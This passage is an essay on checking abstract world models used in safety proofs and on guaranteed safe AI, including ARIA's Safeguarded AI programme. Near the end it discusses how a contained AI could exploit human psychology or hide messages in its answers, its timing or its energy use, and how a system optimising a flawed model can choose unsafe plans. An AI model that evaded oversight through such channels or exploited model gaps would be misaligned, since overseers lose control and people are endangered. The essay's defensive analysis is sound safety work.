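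a(x, z, x′, z′) ∧ ¬R′(x, x′).

If no such values exist, the action passes. Otherwise, the values describe a concrete step that the abstract model lacks. The first and third conditions each take one similar query.

Suppose the engineer takes version A of the gas-valve room, which has no interlock, and drops the fan variable f by deleting the conditional effect "if the fan is off, gas enters". The abstract "open" then leads from (v, g) to (1, g). The first and third conditions hold, and the second holds for "shut", "save" and "start". The second fails for "open", where the solver can return v = 0, f = 0, g = 0. The concrete action leads from that state to (1, 0, 1), so the abstract model should have a step from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but it doesn't. The auditor can also see from the solver's answer what went wrong, since in that state someone opens the valve with the fan off.

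The same abstract model passes all the queries for version B, where the interlock blocks "open" unless the fan is on, so no concrete step by "open" changes g. Deleting the effect happens to give exactly the existential abstraction. The auditor doesn't need a general rule about which deletions are allowed, because the queries account for the rest of the model.

The earlier mistake of deleting the fan from the claim "there is never gas and the fan never stops" violates the third condition, because (0, 0, 0) is bad but (0, 0) doesn't count as bad. An abstract model violates the first condition if it leaves out a possible starting point, such as a room that already contains gas.

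Each query is about a single step, however long the system runs. A model with 300 yes/no variables and 50 actions needs 52 queries, each with at most 600 variables, instead of a search through 2^300 states. A solver can still take exponential time in the worst case, but most actions involve only a few variables.

The drawback is that the queries cover every conceivable concrete state, including those the system can't reach. In version A without "save", the fan never stops, so deleting the conditional effect is harmless, but the query for "open" still fails because it also covers states where the fan is off. As before, the auditor can fix this by proving separately that the fan is always on, with one query for the start and one for each action, and then adding "f is true" to the other queries.

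That proof matters. If the auditor accepted "the fan is always on" without proof for the original version A, the faulty deletion would pass.

### What the auditor should ask for

The engineer should supply a certificate that lets the auditor repeat the check without trusting the engineer's tools. It should contain:

- both models in a form that a program can read, the function h, and the definitions of the bad states
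- every fact about the concrete model that the queries assume, with a proof that it holds at the start and that every action preserves it
- for each query, the solver's proof that it has no solution, which a much simpler program can verify
- a set X of abstract states that contains all the initial ones and no bad ones, and that no abstract step leaves.

The set X is the safety proof. If the verifier searched the whole abstract model, X can be the set of states it reached.

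X gives the auditor a second way to check the result. Let Y be the set of concrete states s for which h(s) is in X. If the abstract model meets the three conditions, Y contains every initial concrete state and no bad state. No concrete step leaves Y either, because a step from a state s in Y to a state t has a matching abstract step from h(s) to h(t), which stays in X. So Y is a safety proof for the concrete model, and the auditor can check it without using the abstract model.

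In version B, X consists of (0, 0) and (1, 0), so Y is the set of all states without gas. The check passes because the room starts without gas, and "open", the only action that could bring gas, does so only when the fan is off, which the interlock rules out. The faulty abstract model of version A gives the same X and Y, but the check fails because "open" with the fan off leads from a state without gas to one with gas.

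Checking Y directly is sometimes easier, since only steps that start in Y matter, but the check covers only one claim. The first two conditions don't depend on the claim, so an auditor can verify them once, reuse the abstract model for other claims, and recheck only the third condition each time.

### Two meanings of "sound"

Planning researchers have automated checks that look similar, but most of them test for a different property. Bita Banihashemi, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Yves Lespérance give the definitions that much of this work uses in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions and their effects. An engineer uses it to write a concrete theory and an abstract theory, then defines a mapping between them. The mapping turns each abstract action into a small program of concrete actions and each abstract fact into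 a condition on the concrete state. In their delivery example, "deliver" means unloading the parcel and then getting a signature, and a parcel has "priority" if it is an express parcel or the weather is bad.

A theory can leave some facts open, so several complete descriptions of the world, called its models, may fit it. The abstract theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the concrete theory has a matching model of the abstract theory. It is complete if every model of the abstract theory has a matching model of the concrete one. Two models match if they agree on all abstract facts at the start, an abstract action is possible exactly when its program can run, and the models still match afterwards.

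Soundness in this sense guarantees that if the abstract theory proves that a plan reaches a goal, the concrete theory proves that some way of carrying out the plan does too. A planner can also fill in the abstract actions one at a time without backtracking. In the example, the abstract plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" becomes four road trips, unloading and a signature.

The abstract theory in this example is sound but not complete. It doesn't record whether the parcel has priority, so it allows route B, which is forbidden for priority parcels. The concrete theory records that this parcel is express, so it rules out route B.

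An abstraction can be sound and complete in this sense and still give a false proof of safety. Suppose an engineer describes version A of the room using the abstract facts v and g and only two abstract actions, "shut" and "air and open" ("start" followed by "open"). Airing the room first always keeps the gas out, so the abstract theory correctly describes both actions and proves that there is never gas. But someone in the concrete room can still choose "save" and then "open". The definition doesn't cover this sequence because it applies only to concrete actions that the agent takes as part of an abstract action's program.

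The paper has a constraint that would exclude this case. Every sequence of concrete actions the agent can carry out must consist of the programs of some sequence of abstract actions, although the last program may be unfinished. The constraint is meant to let people follow what an agent is doing and describe it in abstract terms, for example to a client or manager. In the room example, "save" violates it because neither program begins with that action.

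Even with this constraint, the abstract theory doesn't describe what happens partway through a program. The condition "unloaded but not signed for" is false before and after each delivery but true in the middle. A safety proof would need to check these intermediate states separately.

An abstraction that is complete but not sound is no better for safety. In another example from the paper, the concrete theory doesn't specify whether a fact Q is true at the start. If Q is true, one action makes a second action possible. In the abstract theory, Q is false, so it can be proved that nobody can ever take the second action. This abstraction is complete but not sound, and it breaks the first of the three safety conditions because it leaves out a possible initial state in which Q is true.

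Conversely, Version B with the fan dropped is sound for safety. But whether anyone can open the valve depends on the fan, so no theory about v and g alone can keep "open" as an abstract action and be a sound abstraction in the planning sense.

An engineer can prove soundness in the planning sense by checking three conditions on the concrete theory:

- The concrete initial facts imply the abstract ones.
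- The stated precondition of each abstract action holds exactly when its program can run.
- The stated effects of each abstract action are exactly those of its program.

The last two conditions have to hold after any sequence of abstract actions. The word "exactly" means these conditions are stricter than the safety conditions, which allow an abstract model to include outcomes that never happen.

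### Checking an abstract theory with a solver

*Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) automates a check of this kind for generalized planning, which looks for one plan that solves a whole class of problems. An example is clearing block A, however many blocks are on top of it. The abstract model records only the number n of blocks above A and whether the robot is holding a block. One abstract action picks up a block and lowers n, and another puts the block aside.

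Cui and colleagues' exact conditions for soundness refer to every situation the agent can reach, so an ordinary first-order theorem prover cannot check them. The researchers therefore replace reachability with state constraints, which are facts that hold in every reachable state. They also require each abstract action to be deterministic and its program to contain no loops. The check then becomes a set of separate tasks about the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of each abstract action. A technique called regression rewrites each question about the state after a program as a question about the state before it, so the solver never has to follow a long path.

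First-order provers can't count objects directly, so to prove that n falls by one, the system proves that exactly one block stops being above A and that no other block moves there.

The system sends the tasks to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Cui and colleagues tested the system on seven problems with two to four abstract actions, up to five counters and up to eight yes/no facts. It proved all seven abstractions sound, taking 3.5 to 10.2 seconds for each. Three of the abstractions came from Blai Bonet and colleagues, whose method learns an abstraction from sample problems and guarantees it only for those samples. The new check covers every problem in the class, so its result holds for towers of any height.

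The reported experiments include no faulty abstraction, so they don't show how well the system catches mistakes. The system answers "False" when it can't prove at least one of the tasks and "Unknown" when the solver runs out of time. Proving all the tasks is sufficient for soundness but not necessary, so an abstraction that gets "False" may still be sound. The user supplies the state constraints, and none of the tasks prove that they are true. A false constraint could lead the system to accept a faulty abstraction, as the unproved claim about the fan would have done in the room example.

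### Checking a mapping before anyone writes the abstract model

An engineer may have a mapping but no abstract theory yet. For this case, Luo (2023), in *Automated Verification of Propositional Agent Abstraction for Classical Planning*, asks whether any suitable abstract model exists for the mapping. The method handles systems with finitely many states, and each abstract action must stand for a program without loops.

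Luo compares two kinds of abstract step that correspond closely to may-steps and must-steps but use program runs instead of single concrete actions. A suitable abstract model exists if and only if the mapping assigns an abstract state to every relevant reachable state and every may-step is also a must-step.

Luo tests this by asking what an observer who sees only the abstract state would know. The test requires that whenever an abstract action can lead to a certain abstract result, the observer knows that it can. This means the action can lead to that result from every reachable state that looks the same to the observer. The logic CTLK can express such claims about time and knowledge, and model checkers for it already exist. Version B fails this test if the observer can't see the fan, because "open" is then a may-step but not a must-step.

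Luo built a prototype and tested it on several standard planning domains. Unlike the queries for single actions, this check has to cover the reachable states of the concrete system, so it can run into the state explosion that the abstraction was meant to avoid.

Luo's completeness property is the relevant one for a safety proof. An abstraction is complete if every concrete run that the mapping covers has an abstract counterpart, and Luo builds complete abstractions from the same kind of steps as an existential abstraction. "Sound" again means that the agent can carry out abstract plans. Luo notes that a model containing only the initial abstract state is trivially sound in this sense, but such a model is useless for a safety proof.

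### Building the abstract model and rejecting bad mappings

Other methods construct the abstract theory so that it needs no later check. *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, describes earlier attempts. One from 2020 used forgetting, but the theories it produced were generally in second-order logic, which makes them hard to use in practice. Two methods from 2025 produce sound and complete abstractions. Fang and colleagues compute theories with only yes/no facts, for a restricted type of mapping and under certain conditions. Dong and colleagues start from a single planning problem and build an abstract model with counters, provided the problem has what they call "baggable" object types.

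With the 2026 method, an engineer simplifies the model one step at a time. At each step she proposes new abstract actions and facts, says what they mean in concrete terms, and lists what she wants to drop. The method then checks whether a sound abstraction is possible. If one is, regression produces the preconditions and effects of the new actions. Otherwise, the method rejects the step and reports the reason. Soundness carries over from one step to the next, so the final theory is a sound abstraction of the original.

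Banihashemi and colleagues illustrate this with a travel-booking system. The engineer first combines three steps (selecting a hotel room, applying any reward plan and paying) into one action, "book hotel room". She then replaces the facts "selected" and "paid" with "booked". Finally, she hides the customer's balance of reward points and keeps only whether the customer has a reward plan and at least 100 points. This works as long as points never go down, because each booking under a reward plan adds 100.

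The last step fails if customers can also redeem 100 points. A customer with 100 points and one with 200 look the same in the abstract theory, but after redeeming, only the second still has at least 100. The effect of the action depends on a hidden variable, so the method has to reject the step. In general, the engineer can split the action into several or add a fact that distinguishes the states. Here, adding "has at least 200 points" would only move the problem to higher balances, since customers with 200 and 300 points would still look the same.

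The method doesn't yet handle loops, or programs and abstract actions that have several possible outcomes. Banihashemi and colleagues report no experiments beyond this example, and they have yet to build a tool that would run the checks with an SMT solver. They also suggest that large language models could propose mappings for the method to check, but they haven't tested this.

A safety proof could keep the abstraction that the method rejects. The abstract model would only have to include both possible outcomes of redeeming points, one where the customer still has at least 100 and one where they have fewer. "Redeem" would then pass the second safety condition.

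## Variables missing from the full model

An auditor can check that an abstract model is sound for the concrete model. But the concrete model is also somebody's description of the world, and it may lack a variable that matters. The methods described so far can't find a missing variable, because they all take the concrete model as given.

### A blocked duct

In version B of the gas-valve room, an interlock prevents anyone from opening the valve while the fan is off. Suppose the fan pulls air out through a duct that occasionally gets blocked. When it does, gas builds up even while the fan is running. In the real room, "open" lets gas in if the fan is off or the duct is blocked, but the engineer who wrote the model didn't think of the duct.

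Her proof still succeeds. The abstract model without the fan passes all the auditor's queries, and the set of states without gas still counts as a safety proof for the concrete model. Counterexample-guided refinement doesn't help, because it starts from a failed proof and can only restore variables that the concrete model has. But if the duct is blocked, a single action fills the real room with gas.

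The engineer has in effect deleted "or the duct is blocked" from the description of "open". This means assuming that the duct is always clear, just as deleting the conditional effect in version A meant assuming that the fan always runs. Every later abstraction will contain the same assumption, however carefully she computes the abstraction.

Some omissions are harmless. If the model leaves out a padlock on the valve, people can open the valve in more situations in the model than in the real room, which can only cause false alarms. But an engineer who doesn't know about a variable can't tell whether it blocks actions or changes their outcomes.

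She can allow for causes she hasn't thought of by modeling "open" as an action that may or may not let gas in, whatever the fan is doing. The model then covers a blocked duct, a broken fan blade and anything else that could let gas in when the valve opens. It still doesn't cover a cracked pipe, which lets gas in while the valve is shut. The change also means she can no longer prove version B safe.

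### The Wi-Fi handshake

A well-known case is WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure in a formal model, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on it in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*.

When the device receives the third message, it replies with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third. Many devices then reinstalled the key and reset the counter that numbers their encrypted packets. The encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same number twice with the same key, so an attacker who blocked the fourth message could force a reset and decrypt some of the traffic.

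Vanhoef and Piessens say their attack doesn't contradict the earlier proofs. Those proofs showed that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity, and both claims remained true during the attack. But the formal model didn't describe when a device installs the key, so it couldn't represent a device installing it twice.

On this account, the proofs were correct, whereas the proof about the room with the blocked duct reached a conclusion that is false in the real room. But the model had no packet counter, so nobody could state or test the claim that no number is ever used twice. A missing variable can therefore leave a gap in the safety specification as well as in the description of what can happen.

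### What guaranteed safe AI requires of the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all effects relevant to the safety specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them. Applied strictly, this requirement rules out the model without the duct. But someone has to decide which effects are relevant, and that takes knowledge of the variables that might be missing. Where over-approximation isn't feasible, a system can meet the definition with a model that leaves out real steps, and a conclusion proved on such a model may be false in the world.

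Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if built successfully. The last column shows how a relevant variable could still be missing at each level.

| Level | World model | How a variable could go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody has listed the variables |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The data never revealed it, or training discarded it |
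| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made ones | It is absent from the generated models and from those used in the test |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts overlook it |
| 4 | Models verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws cover it, but nobody may know its initial value |
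| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | It can't, but few useful specifications hold in every world |

Level 4, a sound abstraction of physics, comes closest to solving the problem. A blocked duct is an arrangement of matter, so the model has to include it among the possible initial states unless someone supplies evidence that the duct is clear. Anyone who leaves the blockage out therefore has to state an assumption that an auditor can question. Dalrymple and colleagues say that current physics is probably accurate enough for this, provided the specification also keeps the system within the conditions where the theories hold.

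But they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like, which people have to infer from data because nobody can deduce it from physics alone. They also expect the computation to be immense and suggest layering approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles.

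Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at Level 4 or 5. That rating seems generous, since their definition puts a handwritten model at Level 4 only if someone has verified it against the laws of physics. They doubt that handwritten models will be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. AI would have to learn the models for those systems or write them as programs.

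One proposal is to learn a probability distribution over many possible theories, so that the guarantee reflects the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. This guards against a missing variable only if some of the theories include that variable.

An engineer might also mix levels within one system, using a very rigorous model for the sensors and a much weaker one for the people around them. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues propose the nondeterministic models described earlier, which allow a whole class of behaviours. They note that a precise model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence, so it could hardly serve as the simple, trusted part of a safety argument.

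### How often the model is wrong

If nobody can be sure that the model is complete, it might be enough to know how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this gives 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 0.00001. These percentages are lower bounds, and the true figures may be much higher because many errors in a model do no harm.

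The formula is valid only if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened before. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one occurs in every run of 1,000 steps. The guarantee then falls to 1 − nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000.

An engineer could try to measure ε. If she watches about 3,000 independent steps and the model is right every time, she can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001. To be equally confident that ε is below 0.00001, she needs about 300,000 steps without an error. But the estimate applies only to steps like the ones she watched, and the system may later take different ones.

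For example, suppose something blocked the duct in one of every 1,000 recorded openings. A robot in the room earns more reward the more boxes it stores there. The model leaves out the duct, so stacking boxes against the duct doesn't lower the reward it predicts. If the best arrangement covers the duct, every opening lets gas in, and the chance that the model is wrong about an opening rises from 0.001 to 1. This can happen even if the robot doesn't know about the duct, as long as it searches for good plans in a model that is wrong about some of them, as with the system that switched the fan off before every opening to save power. An adversary looking for the model's mistakes would presumably find them faster.

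So ε has to be an upper limit that holds whatever the system chooses to do. Finding such a limit may be possible for causes the system can't influence, such as lightning or cosmic rays that flip bits in a computer's memory. For anything the system can influence, an engineer would have to bound the model's error for every available action in every situation, which is nearly as hard as building the over-approximation she was trying to avoid.

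Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a million safe test miles are little evidence that a self-driving car will be safe if human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars. They add that powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change. For the same reason, any ε measured before the system goes into use may not hold afterwards.

They have several replies to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works only if someone can estimate the uncertainty, and the robot with the boxes shows how an estimate can fail.

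They also argue that an AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably to pose a serious danger, and that if a system can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs a model that is accurate only for the plan it carries out, whereas a verifier needs one that covers every plan the system might choose. And if the accurate model exists only inside the AI system, people may not be able to read or trust it.

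Lastly, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right as a comparison with other approaches. An auditor can read a list of variables and ask why the duct isn't on it, which she can't do with a system that has only passed tests. But the assumption that the duct is clear never appears in the model, so the auditor has to think of it herself.

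### When the model allows too much

The opposite worry is that engineers can't prove anything with a model broad enough to cover everything. If opening the valve may always let gas in, the only policy they can prove safe is one that never opens it. Srivastava and colleagues met the same problem with the dishwasher robot described earlier, because any arm movement might scatter broken dishes across the kitchen. Leaving out the details was no better. If the model records only the dishes' positions on a grid, the best policy under that model may have the robot try to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every way of reaching it.

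Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, responds to such worries in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For instance, its only prediction might be that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For the same reason, a model that allows for uncertainty doesn't need complete data about the initial conditions.

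Ammann's most ambitious example is about viruses. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics she answers, doubts that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would mean simulating a whole body. Ammann replies that proving a virus can't infect people takes much less. It would require modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius, and checking whether any pair lets the virus in. As expected of an over-approximation, this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

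The conclusion that a virus isn't virulent if it can't enter human cells leaves out a variable, the virus's effect on bacteria. The gene for diphtheria toxin is carried by a virus that infects bacteria. The infected bacteria produce the toxin, which harms people even though the virus never enters a human cell. The proposed check could be sound for the claim that a virus can't infect human cells and still miss this danger.

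One commenter on Ammann's post, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, finds it "risible" to claim that sound and non-vacuous over-approximations are feasible. That objection is too strong as a general claim. Clarke and colleagues used over-approximations to verify large circuits decades ago, and interval methods give useful bounds for physical systems whose dynamics are known. The objection is much more convincing for open settings such as a kitchen or a conversation, where nobody has a complete description.

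### A sound over-approximation of human psychology

Ammann's post describes guaranteed safe AI as a way to use systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who has worked on program synthesis, asks her to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that would prevent an AI from exploiting it. The commenter expects the approach to fail here unless it means not building such systems, or using them only where someone can prove a solution both correct and unique. In that case, the commenter asks how much economically valuable work is left.

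The uniqueness condition comes from Ammann's answer to a related worry, that an AI could hide harmful messages in its solutions. If the system has to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, it can only give that solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. When uniqueness is too hard to prove, she suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

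A third commenter turns this into an answer to the challenge. The over-approximation is that people are safe from any attack that uses fewer than N bits of information. Each use of the AI conveys at most one bit, so people must use it fewer than N times. The commenter then lists several complications:

- Drugs, diseases and other physical causes also affect people's minds, so someone has to verify the safety of the physical environment separately.
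- The AI could send extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.
- Tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings could let messages out to the people who use them.
- A thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year, so N has to depend on the time period.
- Nobody knows a safe value of N today. People could spend the first few bits on finding a higher one, and the commenter suggests, presumably as a joke, testing it on volunteers who are killed or frozen afterwards.
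- A proof that AI systems can't coordinate without communicating would allow N bits for each system instead of N in total.

The commenter ends by remarking that none of this prevents human extinction.

This reply has the right form because it treats any message of N bits or more as possibly harmful instead of predicting what people will do. But the whole proof depends on the assumption that shorter messages are harmless. Response time is another missing variable, since a model that records only the answer can't represent a message hidden in the delay.

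The limit would also rule out most of what people use AI for. If a system can choose each word from a thousand possibilities, a 100-word answer can carry about 1,000 bits. Ammann largely accepts this, and doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. She recommends it for managing electrical grids and supply chains, and expects many narrow applications to add up to something broad.

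The two sides agree about conversation more than the tone suggests, but they still disagree about how much the remaining applications matter. The commenter who used "risible" complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but to the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that the work is important.

### Monitoring the system while it runs

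A runtime monitor checks whether the model allows what happens and raises an alarm if it doesn't. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from a verified model of a physical system and its controller. Each monitor is a formula about the measured values before and after a step. If the formula holds, the model allows the step, so the safety proof still applies to what has happened so far.

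In the room, a monitor for the valve, the fan and the gas would detect the blocked duct as soon as someone opened the valve, because version B never allows gas to appear. But by then the room would already contain gas. A sensor that measures the concentration could help, because even a trace of gas would contradict the model long before the level became dangerous. Monitoring therefore works best when a missing variable gradually affects something the sensors measure. In the Wi-Fi attack, a monitor that checked only the order of the messages would probably have raised no alarm, since the standard allows the access point to repeat the third message.

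After an alarm, the system needs a safe fallback. Ammann describes an arrangement with two controllers, one advanced and one cautious. Before the advanced controller acts, a verifier looks about two steps ahead and checks that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it couldn't, the cautious controller takes over. The verifier doesn't have to check long plans, but it still uses the model to decide which states are recoverable. If the cautious controller's emergency measure is to start the fan, a blocked duct makes that measure fail too.

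The critic quoted earlier supports monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but one that depends on the model gives people a good reason to keep checking the model.

### Repairing the model from observations

A program can also use observations to correct a model. Thomason and Kress-Gazit (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair for Symbolic-Geometric Action Abstractions*, do this for models of robot actions. A person supplies a first description of an action, which may be wrong. The program tries the action in various states, looks for results that the description predicts wrongly, and edits the formulas for the action's preconditions and effects. In one example, a robot can push an object only if its gripper is empty, it is within 5 cm of the object and the path to the target is clear.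 If the description leaves out the third condition, the program can find the mistake when a push fails because an obstacle is in the way.

Thomason and Kress-Gazit needed only a handful of observations to improve the descriptions of common actions in their demonstrations. But a repaired description is only correct for the observations made so far. They explain that nobody can check every case for most realistic actions, because positions vary continuously and some combinations are dangerous to try.

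The program also works with a fixed set of variables. It can add the condition that the path is clear because the model already records where objects are. If the obstacle were a sheet of glass that the robot's sensors miss, the same push from the same recorded state would sometimes work and sometimes do nothing. Under the paper's definition, the precondition would have to be both true and false in that state, so no repair could be correct. In practice, exact positions rarely repeat, so the program might instead attribute the failure to some irrelevant difference between a successful push and a failed one.

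The room is an easier case. Opening the valve always changes something, and the definition allows an action to have several possible results. After one accident with the blocked duct, a repair could add the result "gas may enter even with the fan on". The model would then account for the duct without having a variable for it, as if the engineer had left the effect open from the start. But this repair is possible only after someone has observed the accident, which is acceptable for a dropped plate but not for an explosion.

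### Restricting the setting

Engineers can also change the world to fit the model. They could put a cage around the duct so that nobody can cover it, or inspect the duct before each use. A better interlock would measure airflow instead of checking whether the fan is on. It would keep the valve shut if anything reduced the airflow, whether a blocked duct, a broken blade or something nobody had thought of.

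Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, defends a similar strategy in a comment on Ammann's post. He points out that engineers routinely design systems so that simple models suffice, as chip designers do with rules that make circuits behave predictably. For DNA synthesis, he proposes that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and that the machine refuse all others, so no program would have to work out which sequences are dangerous. The proof then has to cover only the machine and the list. The board could still make a mistake, but an AI system couldn't get around the list by finding a sequence the board had never considered.

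Limiting how long a system runs also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. With ε = 0.001, the bound for a period of 10 steps is 99%. Over a hundred such periods, or 1,000 steps, the bound still falls to 37% unless people use the breaks to find and fix errors in the model.

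### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme, led at first by Dalrymple, originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs.

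Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models improved faster than he had expected. He cancelled a competition to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme, because he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. Ammann, by then the programme director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that work went to building tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

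The theory teams are still working on over-approximation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, their ultimate goal is to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". They intend to define languages for writing world models, rather than model any particular part of the world. The languages should be able to describe discrete and continuous systems, probabilities, and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

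The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between systems such as power grids and water supplies. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because code describes what a computer will do far more completely than any model describes a kitchen. But a model of a digital system can still omit an important step, as the model of the Wi-Fi handshake did.

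Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools to help people audit these, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and to monitor systems while they run. Critics called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the original paper was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would serve as tests. In May 2026, the tools were fully funded, some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.
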